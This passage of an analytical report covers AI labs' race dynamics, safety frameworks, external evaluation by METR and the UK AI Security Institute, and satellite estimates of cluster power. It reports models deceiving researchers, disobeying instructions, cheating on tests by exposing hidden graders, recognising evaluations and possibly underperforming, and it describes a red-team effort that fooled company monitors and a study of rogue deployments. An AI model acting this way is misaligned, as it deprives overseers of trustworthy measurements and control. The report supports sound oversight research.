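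The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep choosing how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances. Once the more capable of their AIs is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In one equilibrium, tied firms both pause if they are only slightly past that point and race if they are well past it. In the 2013 model, two tied teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions.

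The newer result is only partly reassuring, because racing at full speed is also an equilibrium, even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Two firms can stay out of the race if each expects the other to hold back, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race depended most on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the race. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This is evidence of cause, since the researchers controlled the race, but it may not apply to companies, which have safety teams, customers and lawyers that the players lacked.

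### What companies have put in writing

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework containing the clause was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

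Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when it replaced a promise it had made in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic explains that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, but adds that this had not yet happened.

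Two of its new commitments can still require a delay once a model is "highly capable", which roughly means able to automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
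- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their level of safety.

The first commitment resembles the 2013 formula, in which the leader can take as many precautions as its lead allows. Neither commitment applies in a close race between companies that can't see each other's safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company. This gap in the commitments may already matter, because on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

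Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), Google considers how much risk a release would add beyond what is already available. If similarly capable models are on the market with few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own model "likely low". Google can also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this reasoning is part of the ordinary decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Google also argues that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

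A good argument for these clauses is that a safeguard on one model does little if criminals can use an equally capable model without it. But if each company treats the others' weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own, all of them can end up with weaker protection than any of them wanted. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits this risk more than Google's comparison does.

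The three clauses are strong evidence that competition affects what companies promise, but only indirect evidence about how long they test, because none of the clauses sets a shorter testing period.

### Missing and late system cards

Companies have sometimes released a model before publishing its safety results, or without publishing a separate report at all. Three cases from 2025 came with different explanations:

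| Model | Release | System card or model card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | Google called the release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities; the results came later |

OpenAI's explanation is the most convincing of the three, because the company released its more capable o3, with a system card, two days after GPT-4.1. Google's is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of LMArena, the public could use it from the start, and calling it experimental didn't reduce what users could do with it.

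A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. The company may have run them and put off writing the report, or decided that a small update didn't need a new one. None of the three companies cited competition as a reason. These cases do show that a company can release a model before outsiders can check its safety claims. For Grok 4, that gap lasted six weeks.

### Two resignations

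Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, also replied that Coxon was right, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

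In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was concerned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut ...". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his stated motives more credible, but he still owned OpenAI shares, and his account contains no example of a shortened test.

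David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants.

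OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't address Robinson's point about time, since a company can improve its safeguards and still rush. His account is good evidence of pressure inside OpenAI, but launches could come quickly for reasons other than rivalry, such as the company's own habits, customer demand or faster research.

### Models that companies held back

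Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Two months later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

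The restriction was real, but it can still fit the theory of racing, because a company with a large lead can wait to release its model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) judged Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model in 2022 and began selling it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

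OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is harder for the theory to explain, because the company had close rivals. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

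The decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available in November. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure to show restraint. Still, the tests changed what OpenAI released, so they were more than a formality.

OpenAI also postponed the release of its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released them in early August. It had a particular reason for caution, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

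Companies have commercial reasons to test well, too. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Some of its expert testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because other results looked good. An agent that acts without permission is also hard to sell to businesses, so the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a problem even for a company that cared only about profit.

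This incentive is weaker for dangers that customers don't see. A buyer soon notices an agent that deletes files, but not a small increase in the chance that someone else will use the model to make a weapon. Competition could therefore make companies test more for reliability and less for rare catastrophic risks. The total number of days spent on testing would not show such a change.

### Cause or coincidence

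The best-documented case of competition shortening tests is GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Some outside experts had worked on the model for longer, so the time pressure mainly affected the later, internal tests. If both reports are right, OpenAI chose its launch date because of Google's conference, and that date limited the time for testing.

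Other evidence shows only that two things happened at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day in February 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The shared date suggests a race, but nobody has shown that Anthropic would otherwise have given the institute longer. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's clause on rivals came shortly after reports that the company had shortened its safety reviews, but the timing doesn't show that the two are linked. By contrast, METR got more time with OpenAI's new models in 2025 than in 2024, even though competition was growing.

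Shorter tests can have causes other than competition. Automation makes some of them faster, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. Google repeats its full assessment only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for releasing it. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

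A better study would take models of similar importance and compare launches that came just before or after a rival's with launches that did not. It would need the planned and actual dates of each test, and a record of what testers dropped. Companies have these records but rarely publish them. It is reasonable to believe that competition sometimes shortens tests, but without these records there is no good estimate of how often or by how much.

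### Does an expensive cluster add pressure?

There is no public evidence that money already spent on a cluster makes a company test less. In principle it should make no difference, because the money is gone whether the model comes out this week or next month. Executives may not always reason that way, especially after promising investors a return, but neither Coxon nor Robinson mentions past spending as a reason for testing less in their reported criticism.

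While testers work on a finished model, the cluster can train the next one, run experiments or serve customers, so the roughly $20 million a day that a gigawatt of idle chips loses in value is not normally a cost of testing. A delay does cost the company the income from the new model, and perhaps some customers who choose a rival. A developer that rents all its chips would face the same loss.

Debt could add to the pressure to release a model quickly, since a company that borrowed to build a cluster has to make its payments on time. Income from renting out a cluster reduces that pressure. Anthropic pays SpaceX whether or not Grok 5 is ready, so SpaceX can afford to delay a release longer than a company whose cluster earns money only through its own models.

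## What can outside evaluators establish about a model's capabilities?

An outside evaluator can confirm that a model can do something by watching it succeed. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a failure may come from a poor prompt, a tight time limit or deliberate underperformance. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR found that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

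### What an evaluator needs besides time

An evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and either the final model or a way to tell how far the tested version differs from it. The reasoning a model writes for itself while working on a problem can show whether it failed, refused or underperformed on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of this reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating.

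Hard tasks need a lot of computing. A model that reaches its token limit halfway through a task looks less capable than it is, so METR checks for this before it accepts a failure as genuine.

How a model was trained affects what its test results mean. If the developer trained it on material close to the test, a high score shows less ability than it seems to. Reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence if training rewarded the model for producing it. Evaluators usually have to ask the developer about these details of training. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

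Finally, evaluators have to be free to publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and testers need written approval before they publish. A version without safeguards is never released to the public, so findings from it can stay confidential after the launch. Under one excerpt, most of these duties end after two years, by which time several newer models will have replaced the one tested. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never makes payment depend on a test's results.

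### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access outside evaluators need into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
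| 2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of output tokens, responses of safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of ability, and how safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
| 3, white-box | Activations and gradients, full access to safety filters | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | The best estimate of the model's maximum ability, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

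Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, can save evaluators time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. One who can see the probability of every token can calculate the rate from a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. This works only if the evaluator can write down the answer in advance, so it is little help with a hacking task that takes a day and has countless routes to success.

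Further training on a small set of examples can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. Activations, the results that pass between a model's layers, may reveal deception or hidden knowledge that never appears in its answers. One kind of access can't always replace another. For example, even a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a hidden trigger that would be fairly easy to detect from the model's internals.

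Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. An outsider can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked list of ways past the safeguards would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements. They also think level 2 access is already feasible. They found no case of an outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model, but they worked from public information, so some private arrangements may go further.

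The levels come from a review of research and discussions with experts, and there is no sharp line between what evaluators can establish at each level. They are still useful for judging how much a test described as "independent" could establish. In many outside tests, the evaluator gets level 1 access to the model but much less time than level 1's 20 days.

### The 50% time horizon

METR introduced its best-known measure of ability, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

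To find the horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the horizon, meaning the value of *t* at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

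The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear goals, unlike most office work, and a program can score them. The human times come from people who had never seen the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

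The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026, and the formula shows why. With *b* = 1, a model's horizon is 16 hours if it succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks, and about 250 hours if it succeeds on 94% of them. A few dozen runs on the longest tasks can determine which estimate METR gets.

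### GPT-5.6 Sol

This problem became acute when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR roughly level 1 access: the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to running it in OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire.

METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some interim submissions, for example, Sol included code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would score its final answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

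| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, the three estimates equal about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and almost seven weeks of work. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years, but that interval provides very little information because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the fit. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

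The standard method is probably the closest to a lower limit, because it gives no credit to a model that cheats on a task it might have been able to solve honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because finding the answer in hidden code doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. METR could narrow the range by taking more time to repair the tasks and run them again, perhaps with clearer instructions, since it believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

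METR considered none of these estimates robust, but still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. This evidence is reasonable for a model that follows the trend, but it would be much weaker for a model that departed from it, and outside tests matter most for such models.

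OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and says their review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

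### Claude Opus 5.5

Three months later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of how well Opus 5.5 reasons about concepts. METR focused on whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was keeping to its own thresholds.

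Anthropic's terms differed somewhat from OpenAI's. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. In both cases, readers rely on METR's word that the company did not change anything important.

In that system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that external testing supported this. It also said its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. Outside evaluators with ten days of access could test the first claim, at least on a few tasks. The second depends on the company's internal records, which METR examined in much more depth for its later study of research speed at Anthropic.

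METR had relied even more on company information for Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5. According to METR (2026), the main evidence was 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, with METR's own tests as support. This gave METR a much broader view of the model than it could have formed on its own in ten days, but Anthropic chose and produced most of the evidence.

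### Why the tests run out

Benchmarks stop being useful when the best models score near the top. METR had tried to prevent this in January 2026 by enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Little more than three months later, it added the warning about horizons above 16 hours, on the day it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That model's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder.

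In November, METR published a new set of results that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have room to improve on such tasks, but some of the tasks need human judges, so evaluators can't simply run thousands overnight before a launch.

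A different problem with hard cybersecurity tests is their price. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 50 flaws for a test would therefore cost $2.5 million to $5 million. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

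Evaluators' access can be limited even when the developer is willing to give it. Axios reports that several testers often share one connection with a cap on use. METR's full set of about 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. If a cap allowed only 20 runs at a time and each took eight hours, the full set would take almost 17 days, longer than the two weeks METR had with Opus 5.5.

Limited access also makes it harder to deal with models that recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it didn't say so (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic needed white-box access to check for this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, so outside evaluators with only level 1 access can't repeat the check.

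Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that many of these limits exist because the tests are voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side". METR's evaluations depend heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 model evaluations done in partnership with developers, all of OpenAI or Anthropic models. The three done without a partner covered DeepSeek and Qwen models. If companies stopped cooperating, METR would lose the free access and tokens they provide.

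### Reviewing a company instead of a release

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it robust against serious efforts to find it and shut it down.

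Evaluators working inside a company can find weaknesses that tests of a model alone would miss. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the company's monitoring software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. Monitors that could read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the weakness was hard for an AI to exploit.

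A periodic review also covers models that the company never releases, and it has no launch deadline. METR considers it much more promising than release tests for judging the risk from misaligned models. The two can also support each other. METR used the report as background for its short tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so it didn't have to start from scratch each time.

The review was soon out of date, however. It covered the four weeks up to March 16, but METR published it about nine weeks later, on May 19, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Reviews every six months can also miss a model that a company trains and releases between them, and they provide little evidence about whether a particular product's safeguards will withstand malicious users.

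The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. This admission makes the report more credible, but its favourable findings deserve a little more caution than its unfavourable ones.

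### How long the public waited for the Astra results

The UK AI Security Institute works for a government, but its findings can also reach the public late. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

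By then GPT-6 Astra had been out for 89 days, and OpenAI had cancelled one successor and released another. The delay for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, was a month at most. These figures measure only how long the public waited. The institute had some access to GPT-6 Astra before release and may have told OpenAI or the British government about its results much earlier.

The result is strong evidence of the models' ability, since they did the work in front of an outside evaluator, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public product. The institute switched the safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. The result still supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

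The median cost of running the test with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per run. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, less than the price of one unpublished software flaw. Building a test of this kind that is hard enough for the models is likely to cost far more than running it.

### What outsiders still take on trust

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can rerun public benchmarks to confirm its scores, and can reproduce a jailbreak or a successful attack if they have the details. But Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that nobody outside Anthropic could check the comparisons on the launch page for Opus 5.5, because of what the company lets customers observe. The seller of a hosted model can change its quality with a setting that buyers can't see, so an outsider who gets a lower score may not know whether the original figure was wrong or the service has changed.

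Failed tests alone don't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. METR concluded that rogue agents would be unable to hide on a large scale by combining the agents' weak results in strategy and stealth with evidence about how the companies could catch them. It argued in part that the models need written reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read their plans. METR partly checked this itself by testing models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and it also used information from the companies about how their models were built. It had only the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

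Outside evaluators also take other important facts on trust. They can seldom prove that the model they tested is the one customers get, that a company's list of internal incidents is complete, or that its unpublished test results agree with the published ones. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, and a false one would damage the company if it came out, but the evaluator can't verify it without seeing the results.

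Outside evaluators could eventually check some of these facts without exposing a company's secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which an evaluator could test a model without copying it or showing the developer the test questions. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that could let a developer prove a statement about its training data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both must become more efficient before they work reliably on large computations.

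## What can outsiders learn about a cluster from outside it?

Satellite images, permits and company documents let outsiders estimate a large site's power to within a factor of about 1.4 in most cases, and its computing capacity less precisely. They show little about what the chips are doing. Learning that requires access to the chips or their records, and most published tests of methods that rely on this access used small models.

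### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI usually gets a rough location from a news report or a permit. Its analysts then search satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised Amazon's buildings by their similarity to the company's buildings in Indiana.

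Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show equipment, but new ones appear often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Analysts buy images with pixels covering 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on cooling units. Air-quality permits list the number and size of a site's diesel generators. The generators often cover the site's whole peak demand, so their total capacity gives a second estimate of its power. This works less well at the largest AI sites, where generators increasingly cover only part of the demand.

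Two formulas lead from the cooling equipment to the chips:

> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

> number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads for servers and other IT equipment)

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling system removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as IT equipment, so its capacity lies between IT power and facility power. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and Epoch's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 MW. If facility power is 1.2 times IT power, as is usual for Google, the building's IT power is between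 about 175 and 210 MW.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building. Unless the company has disclosed which chips it uses, Epoch assumes that a new building holds the kinds its owner bought about a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can throw off the estimate of computing power by a lot, because chips differ in how much computing they provide per megawatt. By the estimates given earlier, Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and New Carlisle only about 790.

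Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as a number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These checks slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it on the same data.

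Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's air-cooled buildings, such as those at New Carlisle. Comparing several sources is the best protection against such errors. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

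### The first stage of Colossus 2

In early September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, close to the 119 that SemiAnalysis had counted two weeks before. Epoch judged that they could support 200 MW. Suppose this is IT power, and that each GB200 processor needs 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. The table carries the errors from Epoch's checks through to the length of the base example, which takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s:

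| | Low | Central | High | From SpaceX's later filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 200 MW | 260 MW | 239 MW |
| Processors | 78,000 | 92,000 | 119,000 | 110,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 197,000 | 232,000 | 302,000 | 278,000 |
| Length of the base example | 74 days | 62 days | 48 days | 52 days |

The filing's figures fall inside the range. If the cooling estimate had been wrong by a factor of two, the run could have taken from 31 to 125 days.

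### The gigawatt that Musk announced in January

On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He promised it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch replied that the site was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. Epoch had found about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware story. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter.

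Errors in the method could not explain the gap. At a ratio of 1.4, a one-gigawatt facility contains about 714 MW of computers and needs at least that much cooling. Even if Epoch's estimate had been too low by the full factor of two, the site would have had 700 MW, while the 550,000 GPUs would have needed about 1,200 MW.

Epoch AI's later estimates show how the site grew. The October 2026 figures are the newer ones that Winer reports, and the processor counts for June and October follow from the H100-equivalents:

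| Date | IT power | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 110,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 220,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 440,000 |
| October 28, 2026 | 1,246 MW | About 580,000 |

By these estimates, the site passed a gigawatt of facility power about five months after Musk's announcement and reached 550,000 GPUs between June and October. In January, Epoch had forecast May, which was about a month too early. Musk may have been counting equipment that was on order or only partly installed.

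3DTested reports no reply from xAI, only an answer from xAI's Grok chatbot that the launch might happen in phases. SpaceX's filing in May is better evidence, because a company can face legal action over false statements to investors. The filing gave a combined figure of about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. If that means the power of the GPU servers, Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 MW and Colossus 2 for about 700 MW. The Colossus 2 figure falls between Epoch's figures for April and June, which work out at about 430 and 830 MW of server power.

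Epoch AI could also compare three methods for June. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, while the chips listed in the filing implied 946 MW. Cleanview had separately counted about 59 turbines, with a total capacity of 1,300 MW, in satellite images from mid-May. Dividing that capacity by 1.4 gives 930 MW, assuming no turbines are held in reserve. The estimates agree well, although Epoch knew the company's figures when it made its own.

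Satellite estimates can go out of date quickly at a site that grows this fast. Epoch ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 by IT power until it took the October image into account. When Musk predicted on December 6 that Colossus 2 would double within about 30 days, the image behind the latest estimate was 39 days old.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei discloses much less about its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, so Epoch had to infer more from images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye ruled out the northern zone because it had far too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

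Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concluded that three of these four buildings were operating. In one satellite image, water vapour seemed to be rising from at least one cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite records the different colours. Cars were also parked outside one building. A local government had announced that the fourth building had passed a completion check, and Epoch AI expected it to open in December.

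Huawei may have installed fewer computers than the 286 MW of cooling can support. Epoch AI applied a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the whole area, which reduces the total for the four buildings to about 216 MW. The three in operation account for 170 MW.

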